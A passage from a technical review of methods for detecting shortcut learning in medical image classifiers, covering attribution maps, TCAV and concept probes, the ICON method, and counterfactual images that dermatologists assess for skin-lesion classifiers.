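Adebayo and colleagues also considered an auditor who doesn't know about the artifact and happens to examine only images without it. For these images, they compared the maps of normal networks with those of networks that relied on the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak on their own scale, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut. The low scores mean the maps differed, but any two separately trained networks may produce different maps. Comparing pairs of normal networks would show how much of the difference is due to the shortcut.

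The second type of explanation was a concept test called TCAV, which estimates how much a feature the auditor names affects a class's score. When the researchers tested for the artifacts by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results were too similar to distinguish normal networks from networks with a shortcut.

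The third type ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how much the error on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight in training. When the test image contained the artifact and the network relied on it, more of the top-ranked training images also contained the artifact. An auditor could notice this only after choosing a test image with the artifact.

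The rankings could also be falsely reassuring. A common check is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. If a network relies on the tag, the most influential images for a tagged hand will tend to be other tagged hands, which all belong to the same class. The shortcut can therefore improve the network's score on this check.

### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible artifacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influential training images or only the classifier's predictions, and said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for use.

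People who saw only predictions gave the networks with a shortcut a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad, the median was 3 for these networks and 4 for normal ones, whether or not participants knew about possible artifacts. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Only the group that saw TCAV results and knew what artifacts to expect gave the networks with a shortcut a median rating below 3, which was 2.

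The study examined how a fairly mixed group of people used one map method on dog photographs. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of rulers in skin images might do better with those images, or might be too used to rulers to find it strange when the map highlights one.

Based on their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues advise using maps only to confirm a visible artifact that the auditor already suspects. The images must contain the artifact, and the map must be for the class that the artifact predicts. For the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, an auditor would compute maps for the benign logit on images with patches. Even if a map highlighted a patch, the auditor would need to confirm the result with an edit because of the false alarms.

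### Why blur is harder to find than a tag

A tag is small and has sharp edges, and someone who sees it highlighted can name it immediately. A blurred background covers most of the image, so its effect is spread over many more pixels. Suppose a tag and a blur each raise a logit by 2 in an image of 50,176 pixels. A tag covering 1% of the image would contribute about 0.004 per pixel, while a blur covering 70% would contribute about 0.00006 per pixel and appear 70 times fainter on the map.

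Blurring also removes edges, which many of these methods tend to highlight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in brain scans with artificial lesions that were diffuse and had no strong boundaries. The network was more than 90% accurate, but integrated gradients and several other methods produced noisy maps that only occasionally lined up with the lesions, and simple edge filters failed completely.

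An attribution map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. If a network relies on a blurred background, even a perfect map only highlights the background, and the auditor still has to work out whether the network is using the blur, the colour or some object there.

But the low scores for blur may exaggerate the failure. The ideal map highlights the whole background, but a network could recognise blur from one small part of it, and a map that correctly highlighted only that part would score badly. An appendix to the paper reports much higher scores for blur in hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, in a separate table and does not explain the discrepancy. The conclusion that blur is hard to detect is based on the lower scores.

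### Information that people can't see in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps that perfectly separated a shortcut from the real object, and others that were pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 for matching the known artifact and the noise scored 0.965, so the measure barely distinguishes the two and is of little use for judging real explanations.

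One proposed method is to train a second classifier to guess from an explanation whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on networks it has not seen. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the classifier is always right. The same scale applies to heatmaps, influential training images and concepts, so they can be compared directly.

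The networks had to recognise simple shapes, and the artifacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each artifact, the researchers trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 of each to test it.

With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on coloured three-dimensional scenes. On the scenes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that had no artifact and came from classes in which the artifact never appeared. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would let a person identify the shortcut.

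This is a good reply to the claim that maps contain no information about a shortcut unless the artifact is in the image, but a much weaker reply to the claim that maps don't help auditors. The second classifier learned from networks the researchers had already labeled as having this shortcut. An auditor usually has one network and no such labels. Someone who could train 100 networks with a known ruler shortcut could more easily test the original network by removing rulers.

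The score could also be high even if the maps don't highlight the artifact. A shortcut may change how a network processes everything else, perhaps because the network learns less about the shapes, and the second classifier could detect that. The maps would then show that the network is different, but not what it relies on. The shapes are also far simpler than photographs of skin, and accuracy varied a lot between the two sets of images.

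### Newer tests

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly strengthened the concern about false alarms. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another, it appeared on half of each, and a third had no watermarks.

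The networks trained on the first version had learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second version had AUCs of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to the same test images with and without a watermark. When the watermark was present, the methods typically gave its area about twice as much importance as the average pixel, regardless of the networks used. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned it as a shortcut or as an irrelevant mark explained only 2% to 3%.

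They also retrained the networks after reversing how the images encode brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. Although the pictures were otherwise the same, some of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. For these methods, the size of the pixel values seems to matter more than edges, but edges fit the results better for two of the others. *CAMEO*'s explanation of the bright ruler may therefore be right for some methods and wrong for others.

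Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may be real. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may have to use an irrelevant watermark to subtract its effect from the animal underneath. Their networks trained without watermarks did worse on the first version of the data (0.85) than on clean images (0.90), so the watermark affected them. But the maps would still mislead an auditor checking whether a network has learned a shortcut. The experiment didn't include Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show how often Grad-CAM maps would be misleading in this way about rulers.

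Results from medical images are similarly discouraging. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods on images where the researchers had verified that a marked region affected the model's answer. None was consistently accurate, and Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did poorly. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps remained nearly identical after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

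### Colour, skin tone and body site

Attribution maps are most useful when the shortcut is a separate object, such as a ruler, a patch or an ink mark. If a map highlights such an object, the auditor can remove it from the image, though the highlight may turn out to be a false alarm. *Ensuring medical AI safety* also lists colour shifts among the shortcuts in medical images, but a map can't highlight these because they have no specific location.

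Clark and colleagues tested something close to a colour shift by darkening half of the animal photographs in a training set and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. The resulting networks had an AUC of 0.97 on similar images but 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied heavily on brightness. The researchers then measured the share of importance that five attribution methods assigned to lightness instead of hue or saturation. For four of the methods, this share depended mainly on how bright the test image was, not on whether the network had learned the shortcut.

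Skin tone causes a similar problem. *CAMEO* placed 150 lesions on synthetic skin of six tones. The original classifier changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% for one trained on images with repainted backgrounds. Yet on ordinary images, 55% of the original classifier's GradCAM++ map fell inside the lesion, compared with 44% for the other classifier. Someone who judged the two by their maps would probably have wrongly concluded that the original depended less on the background.

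Repainting the background also removes rulers and dark corners, so skin tone may not have caused every changed diagnosis. But the original classifier's melanoma probability varied by 0.25 on average across the six tones, even though none of those backgrounds had a ruler.

Combining many maps can help if the auditor already suspects a particular property. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In all but 50 of the 10,000 training images, the women had the condition and the men didn't. They trained a second network on data without this correlation and a third to predict sex. For each network, they used Grad-CAM to rank image regions by their typical importance across the test set.

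The first and third networks' rankings of the regions were correlated, even after the researchers controlled for what both shared with the second network's. With one network design, this correlation was 0.90 to 0.92, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions to the training data. By contrast, a simple classifier predicted a patient's sex from the diagnostic network's activations about equally well throughout, with an AUC of 0.92 at the start and 0.91 when the data were balanced. So the combined maps tracked the network's reliance on sex much better than the classifier did, which tested what the network encoded.

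This method requires two extra networks and labels for the suspected property. It also assumes that the same part of the body is in roughly the same place in every image, which is reasonable for chest X-rays but not for close-ups of skin. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead groups maps to find recurring regions, but someone still has to interpret them.

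Body site is probably the hardest of these properties to audit with maps. If a classifier recognises facial skin and uses it to diagnose actinic keratosis, a map might highlight the skin around the lesion. But the map would not show whether the classifier was using pores, fine hair, sun damage or lighting, because they all appear in the same place. Nobody can photograph the same lesion on a face and on a back, so the auditor would have to change these features one at a time.

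## Concept activation vectors and probes

In a concept test, an auditor collects images with a property, such as a ruler, a reddish tint or a medical sign, and images without it, then looks for a difference in the network's activations. The network doesn't need retraining. Unlike attribution maps, concept tests don't rely on location, so an auditor can use them to check separately for properties that appear in the same place, such as the brightness and texture of the skin.

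### From a probe to a TCAV score

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to detect a concept from the activations. To test for rulers, an auditor picks one layer and runs, say, 100 images with a ruler and 100 without one through the network. Each image *x* produces a list of numbers *a*(*x*), one for each unit in the layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

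P(ruler) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*h* · *a*(*x*) + *c*))

Here *h* is the list of weights and *c* is a constant. Training adjusts both to fit the ruler labels but leaves the network unchanged. The auditor then tests the probe on new images. If the probe does better than chance, the layer encodes rulers or something that tends to appear with them.

This doesn't establish that the network uses rulers. Rane and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers erased a property from a network's activations and often found that the network's predictions didn't change.

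In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to go from finding what a network encodes to finding what affects its output. If the activations are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The probe's boundary between "ruler" and "no ruler" is a flat surface in this space, and *h* is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the images with rulers. Dividing *h* by its length gives the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*.

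The next step is to calculate how the melanoma logit would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*. Let *g* be the part of the network between this layer and the melanoma logit. The directional derivative is

*S*(*x*) = lim [*g*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*(*a*(*x*))] / ε = Σⱼ (∂*g*/∂*a*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ

where ε shrinks to zero and *j* runs over the units. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step towards "ruler" would raise the melanoma logit for that image. TCAV, short for testing with CAVs, reports how often this happens:

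TCAV = (melanoma images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all melanoma images)

A score near 1 suggests that the concept raises the melanoma logit, a score near 0 suggests that the concept lowers it, and 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. The score uses only the sign of *S*(*x*), so an image whose logit would barely rise counts as much as one whose logit would rise a lot.

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two sets chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, with a new set of random comparison images each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

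The test removes CAVs that come from noise, but not those that consistently pick up something other than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues used a CAV trained on photographs of chief executives to sort pictures of stripes, the three top-ranked pictures all showed pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits. Changing the comparison images wouldn't fix this, because the suits are in the photographs of executives.

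### First use on skin-lesion classifiers

In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) applied concept tests to these classifiers and believed they were the first to do so. They took a network that the University of Campinas had trained on 9,640 images to distinguish melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). For concepts, they used medical signs that experts had labelled in the PH2 and Derm7pt datasets. They trained 20 CAVs for each sign, and 50 more on images with random labels for comparison.

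The scores matched the medical literature closely. Irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil, both signs of melanoma, had scores above 0.5 for melanoma and below 0.5 for nevi (harmless moles). Regular streaks and typical pigment networks, which are more common in nevi, showed the opposite pattern. Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the neural network uses these signs as dermatologists do.

However, a network that ignores these signs could produce the same scores. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so a probe trained to detect them will partly learn to detect melanomas. A step along its CAV moves the activations towards melanoma in general, which raises the melanoma logit. Comparison with CAVs trained on random labels cannot rule this out, because random labels are not correlated with the diagnosis.

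### Why a score can be exactly 0 or 1

Many image classifiers end with average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Average pooling takes the coarse grid in which each unit records where it found its pattern and replaces it with the grid's average. With two units, the melanoma logit is then

*g* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *b*

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the averages, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the class weights and *b* is a constant. The derivatives are *w*₁ and *w*₂ for every image, so *S*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ for every image too. If this number is positive, all melanoma images count and the TCAV score is 1. If it is negative, none do and the score is 0. The sign depends only on whether the angle between the CAV and the class weights is smaller or larger than 90°.

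Suppose the class weights are (2, −1) and the ruler CAV is (0.6, 0.8), about 80° apart. Then *S*(*x*) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. The auditor retrains the CAV with different comparison images and gets (0.38, 0.92). Now *S*(*x*) = 0.76 − 0.92 = −0.16 for every image, so the score drops from 1 to 0, even though the CAV has turned by only 14° and both effects are small.

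At an earlier layer, the derivatives usually differ between images, so the TCAV score can depend on the images tested. Suppose the logit is 2*a*₁ − max(0, *a*₂ − 1), so the second unit matters only when it is above 1. With the second CAV, *S*(*x*) is 0.76 for images where *a*₂ is below 1 and −0.16 for images where it is above 1. If *a*₂ is below 1 for 70 of 100 melanomas and above 1 for the rest, the TCAV score is 0.7.

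Rahman and colleagues found this problem in two of the three network designs they audited. Every TCAV score for the last layers of these networks was exactly 0 or 1, as were 95.8% of the scores they calculated with Captum, a software library of interpretability methods. This problem is part of the reason their own version of TCAV identified the right concept in only 11 of 16 test networks.

Averaging over many CAVs can hide the problem. Rahman and colleagues trained 20 CAVs for each concept and setting. If every score is 0 or 1, an average of 0.7 means that 14 of the 20 CAVs scored 1, but it is easily misread as 70% of melanomas responding to the concept. Reporting the size of *S*(*x*) as well as its sign avoids this misreading. Using an earlier layer does too, although the score may then depend on which layer is chosen.

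### CAVs that point in the wrong direction

A probe's weights are chosen to best separate images with a concept from images without it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that these weights don't necessarily point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Suppose a timestamp printed on the photograph adds 1 to the first of two units and doesn't affect the second. Hair adds the same amount to both units, and this amount varies a lot between images. Subtracting the second unit from the first is the best way to detect the timestamp, because it cancels out the hair. The CAV is therefore about (0.71, −0.71), although the timestamp moves the activations along (1, 0).

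This can reverse the TCAV score. If the class weights are (1, 2), adding a timestamp raises the melanoma logit by 1. But along the CAV, *S*(*x*) = 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0. The auditor would conclude that timestamps lower the melanoma logit.

Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based CAV, which for a concept that is either present or absent is simply a difference between two averages:

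*v* ∝ (mean activations with the concept) − (mean activations without it)

If hair is equally common in both groups, it cancels out in the subtraction, leaving (1, 0) in the example.

To test this, they added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images from the 2019 ISIC competition and trained a network on the altered dataset. They also trained networks on hand X-rays, brightening 20% of the images in one class, and on computer-generated birds. Since they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept moved the activations and compare this with each CAV.

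The pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, but ordinary CAVs separated images with the concept from images without it better. So an auditor who chose CAVs by their probe accuracy would probably choose the worse one for TCAV. Rescaling the activations before training brought the ordinary CAVs closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based ones were still closer.

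### Correlations in the auditing dataset

A pattern-based CAV only cancels out features that are equally common in both groups. In the invented hospital from the first section, 60% of the images with a ruler showed a melanoma, against 10% of those without one. The difference between the two averages is then

ruler's own effect + (0.6 − 0.1) × (mean for melanomas − mean for nevi)

so half of the difference between melanomas and nevi ends up in the ruler CAV.

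Suppose the first unit is 1 when an image contains a ruler and 0 otherwise, and the second measures the lesion's shape, averaging 2 for melanomas and −2 for nevi. The melanoma logit equals the second unit. The average activation for images with rulers minus the average for images without them is (1, 2), and moving in that direction raises the logit. TCAV therefore gives rulers a score of 1, even though adding a ruler to an image would not change the logit.

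A linear probe may predict rulers better than chance even if the network keeps no information about them beyond its diagnosis. If a layer contains only the diagnosis, and the diagnosis is always correct, a probe can predict a ruler for every melanoma and no ruler for every nevus. It would be right for the 120 melanomas with rulers and the 720 nevi without them, or 840 of the 1,000 images, compared with 800 for always predicting no ruler. Rane and colleagues score probes for such yes-or-no concepts with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and this probe would score 0.5. If rulers were equally common beside melanomas and nevi, the same probe would score 0.

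The main objection to using concept activation vectors or probes in an audit is that the auditing dataset (the held-out images on which the auditor computes the scores) can make a concept look important even when the network doesn't use it.

For a single concept, the auditor can choose images so that melanomas are equally common with and without rulers. That becomes difficult when rulers are also correlated with ink, body sites and particular clinics. Two concepts can also be correlated with each other. In a dataset of celebrity photographs that Rane and colleagues describe, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men, and the CAVs for the two point in nearly the same direction.

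### How ICON divides the variance

Rane and colleagues published ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) in August 2026 as a replacement for testing concepts one at a time. The auditor supplies labels for as many concepts as possible, along with the outcome, which here is the diagnosis. ICON then estimates how much of the variance in a layer, meaning how much its activations differ between images, each of these explains. For every layer,

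shares of all the concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

ICON first rescales every concept and every unit to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Partial least squares, a standard statistical method, then finds a weighted mix of concepts and a weighted mix of units that vary together as strongly as possible. For example, a mix of mostly "ruler" with a little "melanoma" might be paired with units that respond to tick marks. ICON subtracts this pair from the data and repeats the search until a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the concepts and the units.

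ICON then divides the variance explained by each pair among the original concepts. If rulers and melanoma are correlated, either could explain some of the same variance, and the data don't determine which one it should be assigned to. ICON ranks the concepts by their weight in the mix. The top concept gets all the variance it can explain alone, and each of the others gets only variance that the concepts above it leave unexplained. Rane and colleagues chose this rule because it reduces false alarms, and they describe it as a convention.

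Suppose a network ignores rulers, and the diagnosis has a correlation of 0.8 with the network's melanoma logit and 0.5 with rulers. The correlation between rulers and the logit is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. On their own, rulers would seem to explain 0.4² = 16% of the logit's variance. ICON starts with the diagnosis, which explains 0.8² = 64%. Rulers add nothing to that, so their share is 0% and the other 36% is unexplained.

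The same rule can understate a real shortcut. Suppose the network does use rulers, and after rescaling

logit = 0.7 × diagnosis + 0.3 × ruler + noise

When rulers and the diagnosis have correlation *r*, the diagnosis again ranks first and rulers get a share of 0.3² × (1 − *r*²). This share is 6.8% when *r* is 0.5 and 1.7% when *r* is 0.9, although the network uses rulers equally in both cases. If the network relied mostly on rulers, the rule would favour them instead and could hide a smaller contribution from real signs of disease.

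Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on 90 small networks trained on simulated images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance by changing that concept in the simulation. In the last two layers before the output, ICON assigned 34% and 22% of the total importance to the wrong concepts, compared with 52% and 39% for the best of seven other methods. Some concepts had no effect on the images but were correlated with ones that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave these concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON gave them barely changed.

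Partial *R*², a much older method, credits each concept only with the variance that no other concept can explain. At the logit, it did as well as ICON, misassigning 14% of the importance compared with ICON's 15%. ICON did better in the hidden layers, which have many units. There, partial *R*² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's results with about 250.

### The microscope experiment

The skin-cancer experiment used the ten networks described earlier. One was trained on images without a microscope lens, and the others were trained with an artificial lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. Rane and colleagues audited them with ICON, linear probes, ordinary CAVs and pattern-based CAVs, using nine artifacts and nine diagnoses as concepts. To compare the methods, they rescaled each method's scores to add up to 100%, leaving out ICON's unexplained share. A method that scored all 18 concepts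 equally would give each 5.6%.

The first test was whether ICON's score rises with the strength of the shortcut. The audits of all ten networks used the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had a lens. At the logits, the share that ICON gave to the lens rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the network trained with the lens in 90% of melanomas. Before rescaling, the probe and the pattern-based CAV also gave higher scores to networks with the shortcut, but most of the increase was between the clean network and the one trained with the lens in 10% of melanomas, which hardly used the lens.

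They then looked for false alarms by auditing networks for two artifacts absent from their training images, so the correct importance was presumably zero. They audited the clean network for the lens on nine sets of test images, across which the lens's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. They also took the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas and audited it for a timestamp, which they added to a growing share of the test images that had a lens. The table gives the importance each method assigned to the unlearned artifact in the last two layers.

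| | Lens, clean network | Timestamp, network trained with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the test images | 0.30 to 0.94 with melanoma | 0.32 to 0.95 with the lens |
| ICON | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Linear probe | Rises with the correlation, up to 12% | Rises with the correlation |
| Ordinary CAV | High and erratic | 0.5% to 11% |
| Pattern-based CAV | High and erratic | About 9% |

The probe's result is strong evidence for the main objection. The network was the same in all nine audits for the lens, so the increase in the probe's score can only have come from the test images. This holds even if the true importance of the lens was not exactly zero, because it would not have risen while the network stayed the same.

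The comparison is less fair to TCAV. At the logits, a step along a given CAV changes the melanoma logit by the same amount for every image, so TCAV has the saturation problem described above. It might have done better at an earlier layer.

ICON's low scores are encouraging, but its rule for shared variance makes low scores likely in this test. When the lens has a correlation of 0.94 with melanoma, the diagnosis also explains nearly everything the lens could explain, and ICON assigns that shared variance to the diagnosis if the diagnosis ranks first. A network that used the lens a little might get a similarly low score. ICON's sensitivity test doesn't rule this out, because it used images in which the correlation was only 0.30.

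The missing test is an audit of a network with a known lens shortcut, using images where the lens is strongly correlated with melanoma. This matters because an auditor's images often come from the same source as the training data and have the same correlations. For example, Nauta and colleagues found coloured patches only in the benign images of the ISIC archive.

Rane and colleagues also compared layers. In both the clean network and the one trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, ICON assigned the lens some importance in the early convolutional layers. That importance disappeared from the fourth layer before the logits onwards in the clean network, but persisted to the output in the other. They suggest using this pattern to distinguish concepts that a network merely encodes from those that drive its predictions. This is plausible, but they trained only one network at each planting rate,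 so it isn't clear how much the pattern would vary between training runs.

### What ICON leaves unexplained

ICON assumes that activations rise or fall in proportion to each concept. A network could respond to rulers by raising a unit's activation for dark lesions and lowering it for pale ones. If the two effects cancelled out on average, ICON would attribute none of that unit's variance to rulers and would count the variance they caused as unexplained. Linear probes and CAVs would also miss this effect.

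Concepts that aren't on the auditor's list also end up in the unexplained share. In the skin-cancer networks, this share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the logits, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas. ICON's unexplained share is useful because it signals that the list is incomplete, which probes and CAVs don't do, but the auditor can't tell from it what to add or whether the cause is a missing concept or a nonlinear one. Adebayo and colleagues found the same dependence on a list with TCAV, which revealed a planted tag only when they tested for that tag specifically.

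The labels can be incomplete too. Rane and colleagues list 260 images with a ruler in the 2019 ISIC data, whereas Wegley and colleagues counted 3,445 images with ruler marks in the same data. The definitions probably differ, and Rane and colleagues label one type of ruler separately, but this may not explain the whole gap. Images with unlabelled rulers are treated as having no ruler, which makes it harder for any of these methods to detect an effect of rulers.

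The labels come from *Ensuring medical AI safety*, which describes a way to find artifacts with CAVs. Annotators train a CAV on a few known examples, calculate *v* · *a*(*x*) for the remaining images and inspect those with the highest values. They then correct the labels and retrain the CAV. CAVs suit this task because finding images with a ruler only requires the network to encode rulers, but the method may miss rulers that the network doesn't encode clearly.

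ICON's shares also depend on how common an artifact is. Suppose ink raises the melanoma logit by one standard deviation in every image that has it, and is unrelated to the diagnosis. Ink then explains 20% of the variance if half of the images have it, but only 2.4% if 2.5% have it, as in the 2019 ISIC data. A small share can therefore reflect a strong effect on a few patients, and an auditor concerned about them should look at the change in the logit for each image.

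Because ICON only measures correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with other tests. They did this for a network that predicts people's age from brain scans. A linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age itself, probably because retired people are older. ICON gave employment status a share of almost zero. A statistical test found no clear sign that the prediction depended on employment status after accounting for age and seven other concepts. The test did find such a dependence for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. For artifacts in skin images, editing the photograph is a more direct check.

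ICON's developers also designed these tests, including the artifacts and the scoring. The paper does report poor results for pattern-based CAVs, which three of them, Pahde, Dreyer and Samek, had earlier helped develop. It would still be useful for another group to test ICON on artifacts of its own choosing, especially on images where a real shortcut is strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

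## Counterfactual images read by dermatologists

A concept test can only check the concepts on the auditor's list. An auditor can instead train a neural network to produce counterfactual images, which are photographs redrawn so that the classifier labels them differently, and then ask a dermatologist what looks different. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them phone apps, in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the same audit at greater length.

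### Training a network to change the answer

The generator network, *G*, redraws the photographs. It takes a photograph *x* and a target *c*, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's output, from 0–0.1 (benign) to 0.9–1 (malignant). A second network, the discriminator *D*, learns to give high scores to real photographs and low scores to redrawn ones. The classifier doesn't change.

Training adjusts the generator to minimise

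loss = *R* + 3*S* + *K*

averaged over many photographs and targets. The three terms are

*R* = −*D*(*G*(*x*, *c*))

*S* = |*x* − *G*(*x*, *c*₀)| + |*x* − *G*(*G*(*x*, *c*), *c*₀)|

*K* = *t* ln(*t* / *p*) + (1 − *t*) ln((1 − *t*) / (1 − *p*))

*R* is for realism. It is low when the discriminator mistakes the redrawn photograph for a real one.

*S* keeps the redrawn photograph similar to the original. The vertical bars mean the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, and *c*₀ is the range that contains the classifier's output for the original. If the target is *c*₀, the generator should return the photograph unchanged. If the target is another range, the generator should be able to undo its changes.

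*K* measures how far the classifier's output for the redrawn photograph, *p*, is from the midpoint of the target range, *t*. When *t* is 0.95, *K* is about 2.2 for an output of 0.08, 0.49 for 0.5, and less than 0.001 for 0.94.

The generator uses the classifier's derivatives to learn how to lower *K*, so the auditor needs the classifier's weights. DeGrave and colleagues got the weights of the two phone apps by unpacking the apps' Android installation files. The developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to share theirs.

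The researchers chose the weight of 3 on *S* by judgement. Earlier work had used 100, and they lowered it until they could see the differences between the redrawn images. A lower weight allows larger changes, so how much an image changes depends partly on this choice.

### The red dot test

The method modifies an earlier one called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. In the original, the discriminator compared each redrawn photograph with real photographs for which the classifier produced the target output. This rewarded the generator for adding anything common in those photographs, even if it didn't affect the classifier's output. For example, if photographs classified as malignant often contained rulers, the generator would be rewarded for adding rulers. In the modified version, the discriminator compares redrawn photographs with real photographs of all kinds.

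DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tested this change with a planted artifact in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint of the audit. They trained a classifier on images without the artifact, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The modified generator left the dot unchanged, but the original kind altered it, which could have misled an auditor into thinking that the classifier relied on the dot.

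This is good evidence that the change fixed a real problem, but some of the problem may remain. If two features nearly always appear together in real photographs, changing only one may look unrealistic, and even the modified discriminator could push the generator to change both. It would also be useful to test a classifier that does rely on the dot, to see whether the modified generator changes the dot.

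### How the dermatologists read the images

The five classifiers differ a lot in their design and training data.

| Classifier | What it is | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier; a later version has European approval | Ordinary photographs |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Not published |
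| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app | Not published |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic images |

The competition winner combined 90 networks, which was too many to audit, so the researchers trained a version with three. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original.

The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images from the 2019 ISIC competition and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online skin atlases. Both sets contained only melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them. They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each set, ten in total, and each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. They also tested the classifiers on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which none of the classifiers could have seen in training,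 and no classifier did well.

For each photograph, the generator made a benign version with a target output of 0.05 and a malignant version with a target of 0.95. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. This is a sensible precaution, because if the generator slightly blurs every image it produces, both versions will be blurred.

The researchers kept a photograph only if all five classifiers gave its two versions different diagnoses and both dermatologists found the images free of obvious drawing faults. They used 100 ISIC photographs and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, read the pairs independently. A set of 20 took about half an hour, so each would have needed about 24 hours to read all 960. They later excluded another 4% of the images because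 of faults.

The dermatologists didn't know which classifier a pair of images was for or which version was supposed to look malignant. For each pair, they first said which image looked more like a melanoma, then described each difference in their own words and recorded which image had more of the feature. After each dermatologist had read 100 pairs, the researchers grouped similar descriptions into a list, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one entry. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs but could still add new descriptions.

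For each classifier and feature, the score is the share of readings that mention the feature in a given direction:

score = (readings that mention the feature in that direction) / (all readings)

The researchers linked a feature to malignant outputs if its score in the malignant direction was more than twice its score in the benign direction. For example, if dermatologists noted a pinker malignant version in 30% of readings and a pinker benign version in 10%, pinkness would count as a malignant feature. If the figures were 20% and 12%, it would count as neither malignant nor benign.

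DeGrave reports that the two dermatologists typically agreed on whether a feature had an effect and in which direction, but differed in how often they mentioned it. The percentages therefore depend partly on who reads the images, and small differences between percentages probably don't mean much.

### What they found

The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. The table gives the main findings.

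| Feature | Which version had more of it | Whether dermatologists use it to recognise melanoma |
|---|---|---|
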